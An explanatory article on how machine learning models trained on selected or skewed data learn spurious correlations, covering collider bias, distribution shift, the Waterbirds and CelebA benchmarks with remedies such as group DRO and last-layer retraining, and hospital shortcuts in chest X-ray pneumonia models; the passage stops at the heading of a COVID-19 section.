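# How representations learned from partial or biased data diverge from the world

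## Training data as a partial view of the world

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are fitted to examples. Each example usually pairs an input x, such as a photograph, a patient's record or the first half of a sentence, with an answer y, such as a species, a diagnosis or the next word. The examples are a sample of the world, and what the sample contains depends on how it was collected. A photographer picks a subject, a hospital admits some people and sends others home, and a satellite passes overhead at certain hours. The observation process is the set of steps that determine which parts of the world enter the data, and in what form. A model can predict the data from this process very well and still be wrong about the world, because some patterns in the data come from the process itself. Medical statisticians have known a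 version of this problem since the 1940s.

### Representations and what training does to them

Most of the models in the cases that follow are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it, and these intermediate numbers are the model's representation of the input. Researchers often study the last list before the output, as Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues do in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). The output is a simple function of that list, so information missing from the list cannot affect the output.

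Researchers disagree about whether "representation" should mean more than this. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties that an internal state may have in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. The state may carry information about something in the world, which only requires that the two be statistically dependent. The information may be useful for the task. It may be in a format that later stages can readily process. And the system may actually use it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. For example, the signals that leave the retina contain enough information to identify the object a person is looking at, but the brain must process them much further before a simple read-out could name it.

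Researchers usually test for a usable format with a linear probe. They freeze the model, collect its representations of many inputs, and train a simple linear model (a weighted sum of the numbers in each representation) to predict some quantity, such as the position of an object. If the probe does well on new inputs, the representations contain the quantity in an easily readable form. The model may still not use it, because a state can hold relevant, decodable information and play no part in behavior, as Baker and colleagues point out. A probe can also fail when the information is present. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that encode a symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector, where a linear probe misses it.

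What ends up in the representation depends on the training objective. Ideally the developer would choose the parameters w that minimize the expected error over the whole world,

R(w) = E[ℓ(y, f_w(x))],

where f_w(x) is the model's output and ℓ measures how bad that output is when the right answer is y. Nobody can compute this expectation, so the developer minimizes the average error over the n examples at hand:

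R̂(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f_w(xᵢ)).

Empirical risk minimization trains a model by reducing its average error on the training examples. In practice, the training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would change the error on them, adjusts every parameter slightly to lower that error, and repeats this many times. The average error doesn't take into account why a feature goes with an answer. If grass appears in most photographs of cows, a parameter change that makes the model respond to grass lowers the average error, and training keeps it. Exceptions also have little effect on the average. A rule that holds for 95 examples in 100 removes most of the error, and the other five add little to the total.

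### The selection variable

To put the observation process into the mathematics, let S be 1 for a case that enters the data and 0 for a case that does not. The model then learns from p(x, y | S = 1), the distribution of recorded cases, and not from p(x, y), the distribution of all cases. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(x, y | S = 1) = p(x, y) × p(S = 1 | x, y) / p(S = 1).

The factor p(S = 1 | x, y) is the probability that a case with values x and y gets recorded. If it is the same for every case, it cancels and the sample follows the true distribution. Otherwise the sample has selection bias, and collecting more data through the same process only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

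*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) analyzes the standard correction, which weights each training example by p(S = 1) / p(S = 1 | x, y), where S = 1 means the example was selected for the training data. Examples that were less likely to be selected therefore count for more. With exact weights, the expected weighted error on the biased sample equals the expected error in the world. Where selection depends only on x, the developer can estimate the weights from a large unlabeled sample of the world by comparing how often each kind of input occurs there with how often it appears in the training set.

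How far weighting can repair the data depends on which of three defects is present. The first is skewed sampling, where every kind of case has some chance of entering the data but the chances differ. Weighting can in principle correct this. The second is the absence of a whole range of cases. Their probability of selection, p(S = 1 | x, y), is zero, so computing their weight would require dividing by zero. Cortes and colleagues assume that this does not happen, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) assumes the same in its treatment of sample selection. A temperature record with no day above 40 degrees has this defect, and weighting the cooler days cannot produce a hotter one. The third defect is missing variables. If a file of house sales omits the condition of the roof, the model can at best learn the average price over good and bad roofs, even if the sales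 are representative.

### A clinic that records only the sick

Suppose that 10% of a town's people have an ear infection and 10% have a throat infection, and that the two are independent, so that having one makes the other neither more nor less likely. A clinic records everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. (*Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* uses an ear, nose and throat clinic to make the same point without numbers.) For a town of 10,000:

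| | People in the town | People in the clinic's records |
|---|---|---|
| Both infections | 100 | 100 |
| Ear infection only | 900 | 900 |
| Throat infection only | 900 | 900 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,900 |

The records cover 19% of the town. All 900 recorded people without an ear infection have a throat infection, because people are recorded only if they have at least one of the two. Of the 1,000 with an ear infection, 100 (10%) also have a throat infection. The records therefore show a strong negative correlation between two unrelated conditions.

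Suppose a model is trained on the records to predict throat infections from ear infections. It makes the fewest errors by predicting a throat infection for everyone without an ear infection and no throat infection for everyone with one. This rule is right for 1,800 of the 1,900 recorded people, or about 95%. Its accuracy is the same on records held back from training, because those records were selected in the same way. Across the whole town, the rule is right for 1,800 of 10,000 people, or 18%, whereas always predicting no throat infection would be right for 90%.

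The model correctly learned that 10% of people in the town with ear infections also have throat infections, because the clinic records everyone with an ear infection. Its error concerns people without ear infections, and weighting cannot correct it because healthy people have no chance of being recorded. The records would look the same whether the town had 8,100 healthy people or none. This is a problem of identifiability, or what the observed data can determine, which a later section covers.

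Suppose the clinic had also recorded one healthy person in a hundred. It would have records for about 81 healthy people, each given a weight of 100, and the weighted rate of throat infections among people without ear infections would be 900 in 9,000, the correct 10%. But the estimate would depend heavily on how many healthy people happened to be recorded. With 63 it would be 12.5%, and with 99 it would be 8.3%. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports from earlier work that the errors introduced by weighting can become excessively large when selection is strong, and this example is a mild case of that problem.

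Epidemiologists call the mechanism collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both influence, here attendance at the clinic, and restricting the data to one value of it can make the two influences look related. The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described the hospital version in 1946, as Snoep, Morabia and colleagues recount in *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy* (2014). It remained theoretical for decades, until Sackett's *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979) reported a test on real people. Interviewers had asked random samples of the general population about their diseases and recent hospital stays, so the same association could be computed for everyone and for the hospitalized alone. Among all 2,784 people, the odds of a disease of the bones and organs of movement were 1.06 times as high in those with respiratory disease as in those without, practically no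 association. Among the 257 who had been in hospital in the previous six months, the ratio was 4.06. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the association changed direction, with a ratio of 1.89 in the population and 0.37 in the hospital group. The exact hospital figures are unreliable because only five hospitalized people had both conditions in the first comparison and only one in the second. Still, they show that selection can raise or lower an association, depending on whether people with both conditions are more or less likely to be admitted than the rest.

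How well a model trained on a selected sample predicts depends on whether the same selection operates where the model is used. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on people tested in London to predict who will test positive. If people in the North East of England come forward for testing for the same reasons, the model will do well there too, and the associations that selection created may even improve its predictions. But it will underperform if it is used to predict who is infected among all people, tested or not.

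### Kinds of distribution shift

A difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data on which a model is used is a distribution shift. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from a different one are out-of-distribution. Three types have names, according to which part of p(x, y) changes:

- Covariate shift: the inputs p(x) change and the relation p(y | x) does not. A reader of road signs, trained on daytime photographs, has to work at dusk.
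- Label shift: the answers p(y) change, while p(x | y), what each answer looks like, does not. Influenza becomes five times as common in winter, with the same symptoms.
- Concept shift: p(y | x) itself changes. A lender tightens its rules, and an income that used to earn a loan no longer does.

Selection can produce covariate shift, label shift or concept shift without any change in the world. If the chance of being recorded depends only on x, then p(y | x) is the same in the sample as outside it, and the result is covariate shift. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) notes that this assumption makes the correction much easier. If the chance depends only on y, the result is label shift. In the clinic example it depends on both, so the relation between ear and throat infections differs between the records and the general population. This amounts to concept shift, even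 though the diseases themselves have not changed.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A shift may make some properties of the input less informative and leave others as informative as before. A core feature is a property of the input whose relation to the answer stays the same across the conditions of interest. A spurious feature goes with the answer in the training data but not under all of those conditions. Barsbey and colleagues split the input into a core part and a spurious part, x = (x^c, x^s), where p(x^c | y) is the same in training and testing but p(x^s | y) differs. For a classifier that tells cows from camels, the shape of the animal is core. The background is spurious because photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can also stand on a beach. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious features and works on the training distribution,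 such as "green background, therefore cow".

Statisticians call any correlation that is not causal "spurious", but machine learning researchers mostly do not. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers (44%), a correlation was spurious because it failed to generalize to new data, and in 104 (36%) because it was irrelevant to the task. Others used the term because a human would not rely on the correlation or because it did harm. Bell and Wang use tides to illustrate the difference between the statistical and machine learning usages. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. By the definition adopted here, brightness would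 be a core feature as long as the sky stays clear, and a spurious one if the model also has to work under cloud.

Bell and Wang also raise an objection that any definition based on generalization must answer. No correlation holds in every conceivable distribution, so if "spurious" meant "fails somewhere", every feature would be spurious. They rightly complain that researchers rarely specify where a model is supposed to generalize. "Spurious" has a definite meaning only once someone has stated the conditions in which the model will be used. In the Waterbirds data, which the next section examines, the background is spurious because the test's designers decided that birds should be recognizable anywhere. But a warden trying to identify a blurred shape on a lake can reasonably use the lake as evidence.

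Whether a model takes a shortcut depends on the learning method as well as the data. Infinitely many functions fit any finite training set, and they disagree about inputs outside it. The inductive bias of a learning method is its tendency to prefer some of these functions over others that fit equally well. Neural networks tend to favor simple patterns. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model trained by empirical risk minimization will prioritize a spurious feature over the core feature when the spurious one is strongly correlated with the answer and easier to learn.

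In the Double MNIST data used by Barsbey and colleagues, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side. The left digit determines the answer, and the brighter right digit matches the answer in 97.5% of the training images. A model could get every training image right by reading only the left digit. But models trained with a low learning rate (the size of the step by which training changes the parameters) relied more on the bright digit than models trained with a high one, and did worse on test images where it was uninformative. The training images were the same, so the difference must come from the training procedure. It is less clear which setting is safer in general. The survey by Ye and colleagues associates high learning rates with simple patterns shared across examples, which seems to suggest that they would increase reliance on the bright digit.

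### What "diverge" means

A system can misrepresent the world without losing information about it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image. The visual system receives as much information as before, but the person reaches left for an object on the right. For this reason, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adopts three criteria for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state can be wrong.

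Here, a representation diverges from the world when it supports correct answers on the observed data but wrong answers in the other conditions where someone intends to use the model. A network trained on the clinic's records would contain some number that represents "throat infection" and determines the output. That number would be right for 95% of the people on file but wrong for all 8,100 healthy people in the town.

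## Waterbirds: classifying birds by the background

Waterbirds is a collection of images made by cutting a bird out of one photograph and pasting it onto another. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to study networks that recognize an object by its surroundings. Because they chose the backgrounds, they knew exactly how often the background would be misleading.

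### Four groups of photographs

The birds come from a standard collection of bird photographs that includes a pixel-by-pixel outline of each bird. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. They placed each bird on a photograph of an ocean or lake, or of a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds got a water background and 95% of the landbirds got a land background. This produced four groups of very unequal size, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, also list:

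| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Consider a rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water. It is right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It is wrong for all of the other 240. (Always answering "landbird" would be right for 76.8%.)

In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds so that there would be enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. They report average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training set, and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on. The background rule again gets an average accuracy of 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

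They then trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, which had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. After ordinary training (empirical risk minimization), the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. It beat the background rule on both figures, so it took some account of the bird. But it misclassified four in ten test images in its worst group, despite making no mistakes on that group's training images. A large network can memorize a few dozen exceptions without learning anything from them that helps it classify other birds.

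The same thing happens with unedited photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. By Kirichenko and colleagues' proportions, about one man in fifty is blond, compared with about a quarter of the women, so a model that labels every man "not blond" would be right about nearly all of them. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

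### Why the network relies on the background when the bird would be enough

A rule based only on the bird would classify all 4,795 training images correctly, 240 more than the background rule, so average error alone favors the bird rule.

One explanation is that the background is easier to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested how strongly networks can prefer simple patterns. Each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a small photograph of a vehicle in the bottom half. A zero always appeared with an automobile and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. They trained four kinds of network, then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random. The networks did no better than chance when the digit was replaced, but replacing the vehicle had practically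 no effect. Yet one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to classify the vehicles alone.

A second experiment by Shah and colleagues is closer to Waterbirds, because the simple feature was also the less reliable one. Each input was a list of numbers. One number separated the two classes with a single cut and was right 95% of the time. Each of the others was always right but needed six cuts. The networks relied entirely on the simpler number and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. When Shah and colleagues removed that number, the same networks learned the others and reached 100%. A preference for simplicity can therefore outweigh a five-percentage-point gain in accuracy.

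It is harder to say whether this explains why models classify the birds by the background. Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes, and there is no obvious way to count those pieces for lakes and forests. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the spurious features in real photographs are the simple ones.

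*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that a classifier can learn to rely on the background even when the bird is an equally simple and more reliable feature. The paper identifies two causes, geometric skew and statistical skew.

The geometric skew is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Let u measure how much the bird looks like a waterbird (positive) or a landbird (negative), and let s be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The classifier computes the score a·u + b·s and predicts "waterbird" if it is positive. Many pairs of weights (a, b) classify the training data correctly. The max-margin classifier is the pair with the smallest a² + b² that gives every training waterbird a score of at least 1 and every training landbird a score of at most −1. Ordinary training of a linear classifier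 on separable data approaches this max-margin classifier, given enough time.

Suppose first that every waterbird has u = 1 and every landbird has u = −1. The constraint is a + b ≥ 1 for waterbirds on water and a − b ≥ 1 for waterbirds on land. The smallest solution is a = 1, b = 0, which gives the background no weight, however many of the birds match it.

But real birds vary, and a large group is more likely than a small one to contain a very atypical bird. Suppose the least typical of the 1,057 waterbirds on water has u = 0.25, while the least typical of the 56 on land still has u = 1, and that the same holds for landbirds with the backgrounds swapped. The conditions become 0.25a + b ≥ 1 and a − b ≥ 1.

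| | Bird only | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the bird, a | 4 | 1.6 |
| Weight on the background, b | 0 | 0.6 |
| a² + b² | 16 | 2.92 |
| Score of the least typical training waterbird on water | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the least typical training waterbird on land | 4 | 1 |
| Score of a new waterbird on land with u = 0.25 | 1 | −0.2 |

A classifier that relies on shape needs a large weight to classify the untypical bird correctly. The max-margin classifier keeps its weights smaller by using the water to classify that bird and shape to classify the few typical birds on land. Both classifiers are right on all the training data, but the max-margin classifier labels the new bird in the last row a landbird.

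Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the mismatched examples by the core feature alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. Then the background's weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. In the table r is 1/4, which gives loose bounds of 0 and 3. The bounds are more informative when r is near 0 or 1. As the mismatched group shrinks, r approaches 0 and the background's weight must rise toward 1 or above. The weight must approach 0 as the groups become equal in size, because r then approaches 1. The proof relies on the observation that larger samples need larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits and small photographs, but they only suspect that rare, hard examples explain it.

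The statistical skew arises because training always stops after a finite time. In the earlier case where every bird has u = 1 or −1, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. But training starts with both weights at zero, so every image affects the first update equally. That update moves the bird's weight in proportion to 1 and the background's weight in proportion to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Later updates correct this, but they get smaller as the errors shrink, and the background's share of the score falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the share left after 1,000 steps would not halve until about step 1,000,000.

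To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each image, one with a matching spurious feature and one with a mismatched feature. They then copied the matching versions until they outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Copying adds no atypical examples, so it doesn't change the geometry. Networks trained on the copied data still relied more on the spurious feature. They also show that linear classifiers on tasks like these don't rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present. They don't claim this for deep networks on real photographs, where they expect other causes as well.

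### Training for the worst group

If the average error pays too little attention to rare groups, an obvious remedy is to minimize a different quantity. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the expected error in the group where that error is largest:

R_worst(w) = max over groups g of E_g[ℓ(y, f_w(x))].

The version by Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step, the program multiplies q_g by exp(η × the current error in group g), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the network, counting each example in proportion to its group's weight. Groups with high error gradually get more weight.

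Group DRO at first raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but left it at 41.1% on CelebA. The networks were already fitting every training image, so the training error in the worst group was close to zero and there was almost nothing left to minimize. Sagawa and colleagues therefore raised the usual penalty on large parameters ten-thousandfold on Waterbirds, so that neither method could fit every training image. Ordinary training stopped fitting the rare groups, and its worst-group test accuracy fell to 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6%. Adding an allowance for small groups, proportional to 1/√n for a group of n images, raised group DRO's accuracy to 90.5%.

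After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. On CelebA, it reached 88.9%, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Some loss is expected because the background is evidence about the bird when the two are paired in the training set's proportions.

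Plain weighting did nearly as well on Waterbirds. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled equally from all four groups, so that each waterbird on land counted about 62 times as much as each landbird on land, worst-group accuracy was 88.0%. Weighting can correct this kind of skewed sampling because no group is empty.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from a different idea. Instead of groups, it uses several training environments, such as photographs from different places, in which the spurious feature is reliable to different degrees. It looks for a representation Φ on which one and the same classifier v is the best possible in every environment e:

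minimize Σ_e R_e(v∘Φ), where v minimizes R_e(·∘Φ) for every e.

The test used colored handwritten digits, and the task is to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit can predict at most 75% of them. Color matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. If the training environments are the same size, a rule based on color is right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, while a rule based on shape would get 75% in both. The condition on v excludes color because the correct confidence in a prediction based on color is 90% in one environment and 80% in the other, and no single classifier can have both.

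In 2020, an extensive survey of such methods by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested that ordinary training may perform just as well. Nagarajan and colleagues, who cite the survey, add that this does not excuse the failures of ordinary training, and may only mean that nobody had yet found a substantial improvement.

There are several likely reasons. In the digits test, color contains information that shape lacks, so any method that maximizes training accuracy has to use it. In Waterbirds the bird is fully informative, and the trouble comes from the skews. A large network can also satisfy the condition trivially: if it fits every training image, its error is close to zero in every environment, so its classifier is already the best possible in each, whichever features it uses. Finally, common benchmarks offer only three or four training environments, too few to represent the range of conditions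 a model may meet. (What several environments can identify in principle is a separate question, with proofs of its own.)

### The network had encoded the bird

All these methods retrain the whole network, on the assumption that it has learned the wrong features. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They then tested each network on ordinary composites and on the same birds against plain gray.

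| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on gray-background birds reached 95.5% accuracy on the gray test. So the network that had never seen a mismatched bird could classify birds on gray backgrounds almost as well as one trained without the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a composite image is roughly the sum of its scores for the background and the bird. As in the max-margin example, a correct score for the bird can therefore be too small to outweigh the score for the background.

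Their remedy replaces only the last layer, which turns the representation into an answer. They train the network in the ordinary way, discard that layer, and freeze the rest. Then they fit a new last layer on each of ten small random subsets of the validation data, in which all groups are equally large, and average the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, slightly above group DRO, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, slightly below it.

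In Baker and colleagues' terms, the information about the bird was present and in a format that a linear layer could read, but the network gave it too little weight in its answer. On Waterbirds, most of the problem is therefore how the network uses its representation.

This finding does not hold for every shortcut. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so some of their ability to recognize birds may have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the analysis without pretraining, on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the answer in 95% or 99% of training images, a linear probe could identify the other half from the representation almost as well as possible. When the digit always matched, the probe still did well if the other half was a second digit or a piece of clothing, even though the network itself misclassified every image in its worst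 group. But when the other half was a vehicle photograph and the digit always matched, the probe no longer recovered the vehicle with high accuracy, which means the representation itself was deficient. Apparently, a network can fail to encode a difficult feature properly when a much easier one makes it unnecessary.

Recent work that modifies the representation supports the same conclusion. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, cut out each bird automatically and use an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around it. They train the network to give the same bird similar representations on different backgrounds, then apply group DRO. On Waterbirds they report a worst-group accuracy of 92.5%, against 92.3% for last-layer retraining, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.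 On MetaShift, another benchmark that changes an object's context, they report 81.7% against 72.8%. A better representation seems to improve accuracy little on Waterbirds, where the old one already encoded the bird, and more elsewhere.

### Methods that need no group labels

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) replaces the ordinary classifier with a generative one. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image. Once it can label most training images correctly from the background, the error on those images is small and they contribute little to further learning. A generative classifier estimates p(x | y), the probability of the image given each label, and applies Bayes' rule to get the label. It has to account for the whole image, so it must learn about the bird as well as the background.

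For photographs, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from images. To classify a picture, they add noise to it, have the model remove the noise once assuming a waterbird and once assuming a landbird, and choose the label with the smaller error. They trained all models from scratch and used no group labels, even to choose settings. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary classifiers. On CelebA the gain was smaller, from 50.5% to 69.4%.

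On Waterbirds, the generative classifiers may do better under shift simply because they are better at recognizing these images in general. Li and colleagues plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy under shift for many training runs. On CelebA, the generative classifiers did better under shift than their accuracy on familiar data would predict. On Waterbirds, they followed the same trend as the other classifiers but were more accurate on both measures, with 96.8% on familiar data against 88.8% for the others. The two kinds of classifier also use different network designs.

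Barsbey and colleagues, who found that a high learning rate reduces reliance on the brighter of two digits, also studied Waterbirds and CelebA. They connect the effect to confident mistakes on images where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. This would make sense, since a confident mistake causes a large correction under the usual error measures. With a small learning rate, a network can fit the exceptions gradually without making such mistakes.

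### Knowledge from outside the training set

A skeptic could object that the successful remedies don't find the problem on their own, since someone who already knows that the background is misleading has to sort the images by background first. Kirichenko and colleagues largely concede this. They write that virtually all methods in this field use group labels at least to choose their settings, even methods that don't use them in training.

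Results for a method called Just Train Twice give some idea of how much it matters whether settings are chosen using group labels. The method trains one network, finds the images it gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on those images. Kirichenko and colleagues quote its results with settings chosen using group labels, while Li and colleagues ran it without those labels.

| Waterbirds method | Group labels used | Starting point | Worst-group accuracy |
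|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | ImageNet | 74.9% |
| Just Train Twice | To choose settings | ImageNet | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | In training and to choose settings | ImageNet | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | To balance the retraining set | ImageNet | 92.9% |
| Ordinary training | None | From scratch | 32.2% |
| Just Train Twice | None | From scratch | 32.9% |
| Retraining balanced by bird type only | None | From scratch | 31.6% |
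| Generative classifier | None | From scratch | 79.4% |

On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice gained about 12 points over ordinary training with group labels, but less than one without them. On CelebA it gained 34 points with labels and lost 8 without them. The different starting points make the comparison imperfect, but the results fit the objection well. Starting from ImageNet also brings in a kind of outside knowledge, since ImageNet shows objects in far more settings than Waterbirds does.

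Besides labels, the balanced validation set provides more counterexamples for last-layer retraining than the original network was trained on. Sagawa and colleagues set aside 20% of the original training photographs for validation, about 1,200 images, and put half of the waterbirds in them on land. The validation set must therefore contain well over 100 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the whole training set. Sagawa and colleagues note that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training set.

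However, group DRO can achieve most of its gain with labels that only roughly identify the shortcut. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues gave it the attribute "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

The strength of the objection depends on whether the training set contains any exceptions. In Waterbirds as built, 240 images contradict the background rule and none contradict the bird rule, so the data determine which feature is right. The group labels identify the exceptions. If every bird matched its background, the data would no longer determine the right feature. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment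 in which the task is to classify backgrounds instead of birds. The images and labels would still be the same, so no method could tell from the training set which task was intended.

Liu and colleagues get the missing information from CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. They use CLIP to find the parts of each image that correspond to the word "bird", and train their network to base its answer on those parts. This method doesn't require group labels, but someone still has to supply the word. That is easy when the core feature has a name and occupies its own part of the picture, but harder with a chest scan, where a marking left by the hospital can be the shortcut and the signs of disease may be faint and spread over the whole image.

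## Medical images: hospital and patient traits in place of disease

Medical images contain misleading cues that hospitals add unintentionally, unlike the backgrounds that researchers deliberately chose for Waterbirds. Each hospital has its own scanners, markers and mix of patients, which all leave traces in the images. If a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, a model can predict the disease partly by recognizing the hospital.

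### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a widely used image network on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested it on new patients from the same hospitals (internal testing) and on patients from other hospitals (external testing).

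Their measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

| Training data | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
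| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital did worse at the other one. The network trained on both hospitals (last row) had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital's images separately.

The reason is that the AUC compares pairs of images. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. In 73% of all pairs, therefore, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH, and a network that can tell the hospitals apart gets these right without examining the lungs. Suppose a network always gave Mount Sinai images the higher score, and within each hospital did only as well as the table shows. Its pooled AUC would be

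0.73 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.93,

which is almost exactly what Zech and colleagues measured. (The last term covers the few pairs in which the NIH patient is the ill one.) They also scored a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by hospital alone. Its AUC was 0.861.

A network trained to tell the hospitals apart was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images without error. The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white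 reversed. So even a model built for a single hospital could use the department as a shortcut.

To test whether networks use such differences, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
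| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospitals became more unequal, the internal score rose and the gap between it and the score in Indiana widened. There is weaker evidence that the imbalance made the networks worse in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730 and overlaps the interval for the score of 0.732. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals even had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana. The safest conclusion is that the shortcut made the internal score a poor estimate of how well the network recognizes pneumonia.

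Some of the difference between hospitals may also come from the labels. Mount Sinai's labels were more liberal, since an image counted as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

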